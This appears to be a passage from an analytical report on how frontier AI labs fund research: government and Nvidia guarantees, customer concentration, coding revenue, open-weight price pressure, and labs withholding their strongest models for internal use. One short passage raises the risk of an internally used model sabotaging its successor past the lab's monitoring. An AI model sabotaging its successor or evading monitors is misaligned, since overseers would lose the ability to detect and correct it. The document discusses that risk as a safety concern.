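OpenAI found a private guarantor instead. By July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio project, which would let the developer borrow on better terms than OpenAI's own credit allows, much as Friar had hoped a federal guarantee would. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the final amount as $105 billion. In return, OpenAI promised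 to use only Nvidia equipment at the site. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way.

Nvidia's guarantee would be least reliable if demand for AI collapsed, because OpenAI would be more likely to default and Nvidia would be less able to pay. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, but those profits depend on companies continuing to buy AI chips. A federal guarantee would be backed by taxes from the whole economy, so it would protect lenders better in an industry-wide slump.

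### The proposal for a national project

The boldest proposal for public funding came from the U.S.-China commission in November 2024. All 12 members approved a report recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI before China does.

The commission suggested two main tools:

- **Multiyear contracts.** Congress would let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money.
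- **Priority for supplies.** The defence secretary would give the AI industry a "DX rating", which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues.

Under this plan, private companies would still do much of the work, and the government would be a very large and patient customer. A DX rating could matter as much as money while chips and power equipment are scarce, though it would redirect supplies, not increase them. The commission did not say how much Congress should spend.

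Two years later, private companies still run the leading American labs, and no national project has replaced them. Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the Energy Department has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but they found it unclear what such a project would involve. In November 2025, Sacks instead wanted the government to make permits and power easier to obtain and leave AI development to competing companies.

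Political support could still grow. *IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expected them to see AI as a decisive military technology and to fear that China was catching up. That period is not over, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

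### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and the Apollo programme about $98 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Prices have risen by about half since then, so that is roughly $33 billion and $147 billion in today's money. At its current rate, Anthropic spends more on compute in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost.

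Inflation-adjusted figures understate the effort, because the American economy was much smaller at the time. The table shows what the same share of GDP would come to in 2025. Berg and Ho calculated the amounts for the Manhattan Project and NASA as a whole. The amounts for Apollo and energy research were calculated the same way from the Congressional Research Service's GDP shares.

| Programme at its peak | Share of GDP | Equivalent in 2025 | Years of Anthropic's compute bill |
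|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1946 | 0.4% | $122 billion | 3.1 |
| Apollo, 1966 | 0.4% | $122 billion | 3.1 |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $244 billion | 6.1 |
| Federal energy research, 1980 | 0.1% | $31 billion | 0.8 |

The NASA figure may be too high. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total funding in 1966 at one and a half times Apollo's, which implies about 0.6% of GDP, or $183 billion.

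Private companies already spend far more than this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.4% of American GDP, or six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build outside the United States and buy things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if only half the money went to AI, AI spending would still be three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

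The United States could therefore replace one lab's customers much more easily than it could replace the whole industry's investment. Anthropic's current bill equals about 0.13% of GDP. If the bill doubled every year, it would pass the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP after about 19 months. If it quadrupled every year, as the cost of frontier training nearly has, it would pass that share after about ten months.

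These comparisons show what the country can afford, but not whether Congress would approve the spending. The Manhattan Project had wartime support. When its officials went to congressional leaders in February 1944, they received what amounted to a "blank check", even though the leaders knew almost nothing about the work. The project's final cost was about 15 times the original estimate, an overrun that few peacetime programmes could survive.

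### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho assume that a national project would have ample money and political support, and then estimate how large a model it could train by the end of 2027. Their calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, of which 80% goes to hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.
3. The project uses all its chips for one training run of 100 days, at 40% of their maximum speed.
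4. A less precise number format doubles the speed of the calculations.

This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Adding up the chips that American companies were on course to own gives about 3 × 10^29, so Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10^29, between the two. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they think the government could secure by giving the project priority for new gas plants.

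Much of the gain would come from combining chips that separate companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that putting them under one organisation would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. A government could use these chips for research that has no customers, but most of them are available only because companies bought them expecting to sell AI.

A single enormous training run might also be a poor way to spend the money. Labs have to test their methods at smaller scales first, and a larger budget can't always speed up those tests. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for starting a national project, could interrupt the supply of chips.

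### When public money depends on adoption

Who will use the results largely determines how much a public programme depends on adoption. The government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to succeed in a market. The government also funded energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the new technologies had to appeal to private buyers. When oil prices fell, the government lost interest. Funding for most of the programmes dropped steadily through the 1980s, and in 1986 the government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had supported projects too risky for industry.

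AI research could follow either path. An army or intelligence agency could pay for a model that nobody else was allowed to use, and judge it by the military advantage it gave the country. A government that wanted faster economic growth would need firms to adopt the technology, and might cut the budget if they didn't. AGI is also a less definite goal than a bomb or a Moon landing. The U.S.-China commission defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain, and politicians could argue for years about whether a lab was getting close.

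Sovereign funds are closer to ordinary investors. To earn the same return, a Gulf fund that buys a lab's shares needs the same future profits as anyone else who pays that price. It might accept a lower return in exchange for political influence or a data centre at home, so it may wait longer for profits than a pension fund would, but it still has a reason to care about sales.

Public money also tends to arrive slowly. Congress began funding Apollo in 1961, and spending peaked five years later. Even the Manhattan Project took more than three years from President Roosevelt's first approval to a working bomb. By contrast, between January and July, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined spending plans for 2026 by roughly $80 billion, about two-thirds of the annual budget of a project on the Manhattan scale.

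An AI programme would also have to compete for money in each year's budget. Annual appropriations pay for discretionary spending, whose share of the federal budget has shrunk as spending on pensions and health care has grown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context*. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China commission proposed would protect a lab from some of this uncertainty, but Congress would have to approve them first.

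A government could support AI development for less money after a crash, when the data centres already existed. Running them would cost about $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, excluding researchers' pay and rent to the owners. Five gigawatts, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, would therefore cost about $4.5 billion a year, which a large state could easily afford.

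## How few customers could pay for frontier research

A lab that relies on paying customers does not need AI to have spread very far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about a thousandth of the world economy in August 2026, according to You and Bye, and fewer than 12,000 large accounts provide most of Anthropic's revenue. If research depends on sales, it needs widespread adoption only when a lab can't earn enough from a small part of the economy.

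### Two kinds of breadth

A market can be broad because it has many customers or because it covers many kinds of work.

| | One main kind of work | Many kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| **Few customers** | A handful of firms that make coding tools | One government that uses AI in every department |
| **Many customers** | Most of the world's programmers | Most firms and households |

Only the bottom right corner amounts to diffusion across the economy. A lab with few customers can also have many users. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and a company that builds a coding tool on Claude may serve many programmers.

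### Who pays Anthropic

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, according to Sacra. Tully puts the number a year earlier at 950. About 1,900 customers paid more than $1 million, and 250 paid more than $10 million. Together, the customers above $100,000 paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 each.

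Even among the large accounts, a minority pays most of the money. The 10,000 accounts between $100,000 and $1 million can't have paid more than $10 billion in total. If all the counts use the same measure, the 1,900 accounts above $1 million paid at least $16.1 billion, which is 46% of Anthropic's revenue and an average of $8.5 million each.

McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. No customer accounted for more than 10%, whereas two unnamed customers had each provided 12% in 2025. The top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter. If all five had left that quarter, the remaining $13.4 billion of revenue would still have exceeded the compute bill of nearly $10 billion.

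Anthropic also depends on a few sellers. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to Lorica. Many customers buy through these marketplaces, but the three companies control how those customers reach Claude and also offer competing models.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for usage, so a customer's bill can grow without the customer hiring anyone or buying more subscriptions. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue rose about 13-fold over a similar period, so those customers accounted for roughly 70% of the new total. They can cut their spending as easily as they raised it. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily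 contractual".

### How much comes from coding

Anthropic does not appear to publish coding's share of its revenue. The best company figure is for its coding agent, Claude Code. In February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, after more than doubling since the start of the year. Claude Code's run rate was therefore below $1.25 billion in early January, or at most 14% of the company's total of about $9 billion.

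That leaves out coding tools that other companies build on Claude. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that some investors guess Cursor and GitHub Copilot were the two customers that each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If they are right, coding made up more than a third of revenue around the end of 2025, without counting programmers who used Claude in other ways. The share has probably risen since, because coding agents are the most likely cause of this year's surge in sales.

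Anthropic also leads this market. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* puts Claude Code ahead of Cursor ($2 billion) and OpenAI's Codex ($1 billion) in early 2026. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54% and warns that if coding stops growing, Anthropic's revenue base could narrow before the company has found other markets.

Office workers who don't write code spend much less, averaging under $75 a month on Claude's enterprise plan (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

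By contrast, more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but OpenAI's run-rate revenue of about $50 billion comes to less than $50 a year per user, even counting what businesses pay. Anthropic reaches far fewer people and earns more. A lab can therefore earn more than a rival whose AI has spread much more widely.

### What each customer would have to pay

The sales needed to cover a research budget follow from Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026:

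1. Research compute cost $19.4 billion a year.
2. Each dollar of sales left about 85 cents after the cost of serving customers, a gross margin of 85%.
3. At that margin, $19.4 billion of research compute takes $22.8 billion of sales.
4. Divided among the 1,900 customers above $1 million, that is $12 million each.

| Yearly research compute | Sales needed | From each of 250 customers | From each of 1,900 | From each of 11,900 |
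|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19.4 billion | $22.8 billion | $91 million | $12 million | $1.9 million |
| $194 billion (tenfold) | $228 billion | $913 million | $120 million | $19 million |
| $1.94 trillion (hundredfold) | $2.28 trillion | $9.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $192 million |

Anthropic's large accounts paid $26.1 billion over the past year, which already exceeds the amount in the first row. The top five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, or $2.2 billion a year. About ten customers of that size could pay for all the research compute.

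The calculation leaves out staff and marketing costs. It may also leave out the cloud providers' cut of sales, and including that would raise the first row to about $25 billion. But Kahn's research figure probably includes some costs other than compute.

The research compute budget and sales have both grown since June. At the third quarter's rate, research compute costs an estimated $32 billion a year, which takes $38 billion of sales to fund. If large accounts still provide 74% of October's $81 billion run rate, they pay about $60 billion a year.

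### Where the market for coding runs out

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in 20 months. Epoch AI puts the cost of research compute alone at $4.1 billion in 2025, so the spending rate in early 2026 was already nearly five times as high.

Programmers' wages give a rough idea of how much employers might spend on AI that writes code. If we assume that the world has 30 million professional developers and that they cost an average of $50,000 a year each, their wages total $1.5 trillion a year.

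| Research budget | Sales needed, as a share of developers' wages | Total spending on AI coding if Anthropic has 54% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5% | 2.8% of wages |
| Tenfold | 15% | 28% of wages |
| Hundredfold | 152% | 281% of wages |

The tenfold budget is demanding but possible. Employers would have to spend more than a quarter as much on AI as on their programmers, which makes sense if AI raises the programmers' output by more than that or lets employers keep fewer of them. The hundredfold budget would exceed the entire wage bill.

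At an 85% margin, sales equal to the combined wages of all software developers would support a research budget about 66 times as large as in early 2026. Spending that quadruples each year would reach that budget in about three years. Doubling the assumed wage bill to $3 trillion would add only six months. The result depends more on whether wages are the right limit on sales. Companies may order far more software as it gets cheaper, and they could then spend more on AI than they spent on programmers.

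Other office work could support much larger sales. According to Lorica, Anthropic points to more than $40 trillion a year in economic value from knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. The sales needed for a hundredfold budget would be less than 6% of that. But Lorica adds that this value is not the same as revenue available to AI companies. A lab could not collect much of it without spreading AI through many kinds of work.

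### Other rich niches

A lab might postpone that move by finding a few more markets where customers pay as well as software companies do.

Cybersecurity is the most promising way to fund frontier research with few customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits part of Anthropic's growth this year to its Mythos model, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic limits access to approved organisations, so this income requires very little spread of AI. Anthropic has not disclosed how much Mythos earns. To cover a year of research compute, 10,000 such discoveries would have to bring in more than $2 million each.

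**Finance and law** have plenty of well-paid work that is mostly reading and writing. Sacra reports that the accounting firm PwC cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But the contracts with known values are small next to a lab's budget. Anthropic has a $200 million, multi-year agreement with the data company Snowflake, which sells Claude to businesses in many industries. Even if Snowflake's customers spent the whole sum in one year, Anthropic would need about 114 such agreements to cover its research compute.

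A lab that moves into a niche can also lose customers that already sell products there. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. A lab that gets its income from a few companies building on its models risks some of that income each time it enters one of their markets.

Drug discovery could be enormously valuable, but Anthropic has not reported significant revenue from scientific research. One of its own projects suggests that selling tokens to researchers might not bring in much. About 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. At $50 per million tokens, the highest list price among Anthropic's main models, a customer would have paid $10,500 for the search. A lab would have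 to sell more than 1.8 million such searches a year to cover $19.4 billion of research compute. It could earn far more from a share in a successful drug, but only after years of laboratory work and clinical trials.

A **defence** customer has a very large budget but can leave for political reasons. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind its blacklisting of Anthropic, ruling that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the Trump administration, The Information reports. Being blacklisted would have hurt a lab that depended on military contracts much more than one with thousands of business customers.

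None of these markets has yet been shown to match coding. Several of them together might pay for research at its early 2026 scale, but the published contracts are far below the $228 billion needed for a tenfold budget.

### Pressure on prices

The estimates so far are based on a lab keeping 85 cents of every dollar of sales. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to keep that much. A customer can rent chips and run such a model itself, or choose among providers that compete to run it cheaply.

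Frontier labs' coding revenue is especially vulnerable to open-weight models because the makers of coding tools know how to adapt them. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. American providers also offer the newer Kimi K3 without storing customers' data, which removes one reason for a business to avoid a Chinese model. If Cursor really is one of Anthropic's largest customers, Anthropic gets a large part of its income from one of the companies most able to replace Claude.

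When prices fall, a lab's gross profit shrinks by a larger percentage than its revenue, because the cost of running the model does not fall with them. For example, usage that now sells for $1 and costs 15 cents to serve leaves a gross profit of 85 cents.

| Price for the same use | Left for research and other costs | Sales needed for $19.4 billion of research compute | Use needed, compared with today's prices |
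|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.85 | $22.8 billion | 1× |
| $0.50 | $0.35 | $27.7 billion | 2.4× |
| $0.25 | $0.10 | $48.5 billion | 8.5× |

If prices fell by three-quarters, customers would have to use more than eight times as much AI to support the same research. More efficient models would lower serving costs and so reduce the extra usage needed, but rivals can become more efficient too.

So far, Anthropic has sold enough extra use to make up for lower prices. It estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Its Opus 5.5 model also costs 40% less per task than Opus 5, so a customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount.

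Customers have not left in large numbers either. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Claude Code kept its dominant position even as a shift to usage-based pricing sharply raised customers' costs. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks lasts only six to 12 months, but that companies find it harder to replace a tool built into how they test and release software. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure may understate their effect, since a cheap alternative can force a rival to lower its prices without earning much itself.

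A lab with few customers is safest while its models keep improving. If progress slowed, open-weight developers would have time to catch up, and the lab would lose its high margins just when it needed more money for the next advance.

### Two readings of a narrow market

Sales of coding tools could pay for the automation of AI research while most of the economy barely changes. Labs already sell the same coding agents that their own researchers use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites Claude Code's rapid revenue growth, along with tests of coding ability, when estimating how soon AI will automate coding. Sales to programmers may therefore fund AI research and also be an early sign that it is speeding up.

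The timing is just about plausible. If Anthropic's research budget quadrupled each year from its level in early 2026, it would reach ten times that level around the end of 2027, a few months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The coding market might support a budget of that size. After that, better algorithms would have to reduce the money needed, or the new systems would have to earn it in other markets.

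On the other reading, each larger budget forces a lab to expand into kinds of work where people adopt AI more slowly. Anthropic already plans to do this. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company's prospectus describes millions of autonomous collaborators handling assignments that last weeks. But Anthropic's success with programmers is weak evidence that people in other jobs will adopt AI too. Programmers are unusually keen customers, and they can often run a test to check AI's work, whereas a lawyer who asks AI to review a contract may have to read the contract anyway.

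Many businesses also worry about the cost. Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

To replace programmers' money with spending by office workers who don't code, a lab would need 25 million of them paying $75 a month to cover the research compute of early 2026. A budget ten times as large would require 250 million. Those numbers could be much lower if longer and more valuable tasks lead each person to spend more. Otherwise, a lab that outgrows the coding market will need broad adoption, which it has not needed so far.

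## Selling weaker models while using the strongest internally

A lab that needs customers' money can keep its strongest model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Sales would still pay for chips, while the lab's research moved further ahead of anything the public could buy.

Labs already know how to make weaker models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One expected labs to train a large model, keep it to themselves and distil it into the cheaper ones they sell. Selling the smaller model can earn more even if the lab has no need to keep the large one secret. Suppose the large model uses five times as much compute per task, but customers will pay only three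 times as much for its work. If the small model earns $1 per task, the same chips can earn $3 from one task on the large model or $5 from five tasks on the small one.

### What a chip is worth inside the lab

A chip running a lab's research agents can't serve a customer at the same time. Electricity costs little compared with the chip itself, so the owner will keep every chip busy and only has to decide what to use it for, as Stratechery points out. The main cost of using a chip for research is the opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. Microsoft faces the same choice between its researchers and its cloud customers.

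OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) valued its median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day, which is what a customer would have paid at list prices. How much OpenAI gave up through this use depends on how scarce its chips were. The table assumes that a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, and that serving $1 of sales costs 15 cents, as it did for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

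| The lab's situation | What $2,400 of AI use costs the lab | Gain in the researcher's output that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| It has idle chips | Little more than the electricity | Almost none |
| It can rent more chips | About $360 | 9% |
| It has sold all its capacity and can't get more | $2,400 in lost sales | 60% |

Internal use wins easily when chips are available. When they aren't, agents have to make researchers much more productive to justify turning customers away.

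OpenAI's researchers seem to think the agents are worth roughly that much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose a team of ten did without four people for those three months. If each researcher costs $4,000 a day, the team would give up $16,000 of work a day, and agents for the other six would cost $14,400 a day at list prices. On these figures, internal use is worth slightly more than the list price, but it would be worth less if researchers cost under $3,600 a day. The survey question was also hypothetical.

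A former frontier-lab scientist put the value much higher, telling Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' pay. If the same ratio applied to AI at list prices, $2,400 of AI use a day would be worth $24,000, and the lab should use it internally even if customers were waiting to buy it.

Research agents have probably taken only a small part of OpenAI's capacity away from customers so far. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers (an invented figure) and their average use is four times the median because a few people use far more than the rest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' usage at up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the researchers' use would total $2.4 billion at list prices, or about 5% of OpenAI's run-rate revenue.

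That share could grow quickly. An earlier report in OpenAI's series put the median at a little over $600 a day in mid-August, a quarter of the October figure. Emberson finds the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Four more doublings would take the hypothetical $2.4 billion to about $38 billion a year, more than three-quarters of current sales. OpenAI would then have to find more chips, make its agents cheaper to run, limit its researchers' use of them or turn customers away.

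In August, OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, so it limited where staff could run it. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, and other research models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Most of the freed chips therefore stayed in research in the short run, but a week is too short to tell whether OpenAI would eventually have offered such chips to customers.

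### Reasons to hold a model back

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 12 of whom mentioned the advantage of denying competitors a research tool. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that the company's model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). The team had brought some product launches forward by about six months. Sottiaux was promoting the company's own model, but the account suggests that internal use can raise later sales as well as speed up research.

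Preparing a model for the public also takes effort that a lab could put into research. Patel (2026) lists some of this work in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*: filters against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal review and extra training for things customers want. A model used only for AI research doesn't need to be good at designing slides, for example. Patel expects labs to resent this work more as their research speeds up, because they will give up more progress for each month they spend on it.

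Scarce compute came up in ten of the interviews. By mid-2026, demand had outgrown supply so much that Anthropic and other providers were tightening usage limits, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Many of Anthropic's subscribers paid a flat fee, so giving them its Mythos model would have used far more compute without bringing in much more money.

Rivals can also copy what a lab sells. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. Keeping a model internal prevents such copying and protects the lab's prices. A lab also loses little revenue by turning away customers who break its rules. Lorica reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found to be doing so, though an unknown share of them were copying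 its models.

Fear of misuse can keep a model off the market even if selling it would be profitable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and found staff who doubted their companies could ever safely release their strongest models. The US government also delayed releases in the first half of 2026, placing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricting the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

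Patel thinks the misuse argument against releasing a model also applies to using it internally. If a lab's monitoring can't stop a member of the public from using a model to build a weapon, the lab shouldn't trust the same monitoring to catch the model sabotaging its successor. A lab that accepted this would also stop using the model for research, so safety concerns would slow its internal progress as well as its releases.

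### Reasons to sell it

Ten of the interviewees expected financial pressure to push labs to release their models. A startup founder told Field and colleagues, "Holding a model back is expensive." In the founder's view, many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year by showing investors that revenue is growing.

Delaying a model's release is riskier when rivals are releasing theirs. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck argues that OpenAI could hold back a leading model when it was far ahead, but probably can't now. Anthropic faced this pressure in its slow third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, according to Mowshowitz. For at least part of that quarter, Anthropic's staff were using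 stronger models than its customers could buy.

Freely downloadable models limit how far a lab's product can fall behind its rivals'. In 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on the market, according to Epoch AI. If a lab's product fell that far behind, customers could get something equally capable from anyone who rents out chips, and the lab would lose the high margins that pay for its research.

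A successful public model helps a lab recruit, but so does access to a better model that outsiders can't use, which weakens recruitment as a reason to release. Second Thoughts notes that several Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude for Google's own tools. A lab with a strong secret model could offer applicants the best tools in the industry, if it could convince them the model existed.

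### Models that labs kept back

A secret model speeds up research only if the lab uses it for research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "internally deployed" only for models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important systems. A lab may have other unreleased models that it has only trained or tested. Outsiders usually learn that a model exists well before they learn how the lab uses it, if they learn that at all.

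The table covers the best-known cases. Buck supplies the dates for GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

| Model | First known date inside the lab | General sale | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of initial training, 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | By November 2023, under the name Q* | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Summer 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
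| Claude Mythos, first version | 24 February 2026 | Not by late June 2026 | More than 4 months |
| Internal version of Gemini 4 | By 2 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behind the cryptography findings | By 5 December 2026 | Unreleased on that date | Unknown |

OpenAI's olympiad model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Field and colleagues call it a version of GPT-5, but it may not have been the version that customers bought. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI was using the model for AI research.

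Mythos is the clearest case of a lab using a model internally while withholding it from the market. Anthropic's staff had it from 24 February. In April the company announced it, but only let selected organisations use it, to find security flaws. Four months after staff first got it, it was still not on general sale. Patel treats Claude Fable as its public counterpart, but it is hard to say when the public caught up, because US export controls delayed Fable and customers lost access to it for a time.

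Anthropic said it restricted Mythos to prevent misuse. Stratechery argues that it hardly matters whether Mythos was a major security threat, because if it wasn't, a later model will be. It adds that the restriction also saved scarce chips, hindered distillation and kept the model for companies able to pay a high price. Caution and commercial interest both favoured the restriction, so it doesn't show which Anthropic would have followed if they had conflicted.

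The December cases are too recent to show much about delay. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of agents produced the number-theory proofs with an internal version of Gemini 4. The public can use Gemini 4, but it is unknown how far ahead the internal version was. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or give a date for selling the models.

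Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Some delay is probably routine, since a lab has to try out a model before selling it.

These cases don't show that delays are getting longer. The two longest known delays came from OpenAI in the years when it had the least competition. But the recent cases haven't ended yet, and people hear about secret models mainly when a lab has an achievement to announce. A lab that quietly used a model for a year would not appear in the table.

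### How large the gap is

The most systematic estimate relies on data that Anthropic gave to METR, the nonprofit that examined its research this year. METR saw performance figures for unreleased models but, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares internal and public models on a capability index called the AECI, dating each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

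Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the daily gap between internal and public capability from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the time when Fable was unavailable.

On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models were 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. If a point on the AECI represents about the same amount of time, a 5-point lead put Anthropic's staff roughly two and a half months ahead of its customers. This estimate is crude because the two indexes may use different scales.

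Brinton's average is too low if small teams inside Anthropic were using a model before most employees could. It may be too high for a typical year because the count starts with Mythos, an unusually large improvement that Anthropic restricted for an unusual reason. The average also doesn't show whether the gap was growing, and it covers only one lab.

Buck reached a similar figure, estimating that 2.5 months of future public information would be as useful for AI safety work as a job inside a frontier lab. This was a personal judgment, close to the median view of the lab employees Buck consulted. The estimate covers everything an insider learns, including how labs train their models and how trustworthy their managers are, so its agreement with the estimate from Brinton's data may be a coincidence.

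Patel points out that the difference in capability can grow even if the delay stays constant. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a delay of two and a half months covers as much progress as five months used to. If research sped up tenfold, the same delay would cover more than two years of progress at the old pace.

Researchers inside and outside the labs tend to expect more secrecy. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 thought labs or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can speed up AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The team had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the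 subject.

### What the sales of recent models show

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September, which is the strongest evidence against a widening gap between the models labs sell and the ones they use internally.

However, that figure measures the time since a model went on sale, not the time since the lab first used it. Suppose a lab releases a new model every three months, but uses each one internally for a year first. If customers always switch to the latest release, models on sale for less than six months will bring in nearly all the revenue, even though customers are a year behind the lab's researchers.

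Anthropic's own results also support this. Its internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of the ones it sold, over a period that included all or nearly all of the third quarter. Customers were buying the newest products while the lab kept something better. Their purchases show demand for the best model on sale, because they can't compare it with a model they have never used.

The gap can also widen without any slowdown in releases. If internal models improve by 3 points a month and public ones by 2, the gap grows by 12 points in a year. Customers still get a model 24 points better than the one they had a year earlier, so they may never notice that they are falling behind.

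Not all of the 80% reflects demand for capability, either. Labs often make a new model the default, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and some new models do the same work more cheaply. Spending by customers who accept the new default or want a lower bill would look the same in the revenue figures as spending by customers who insist on the strongest model.

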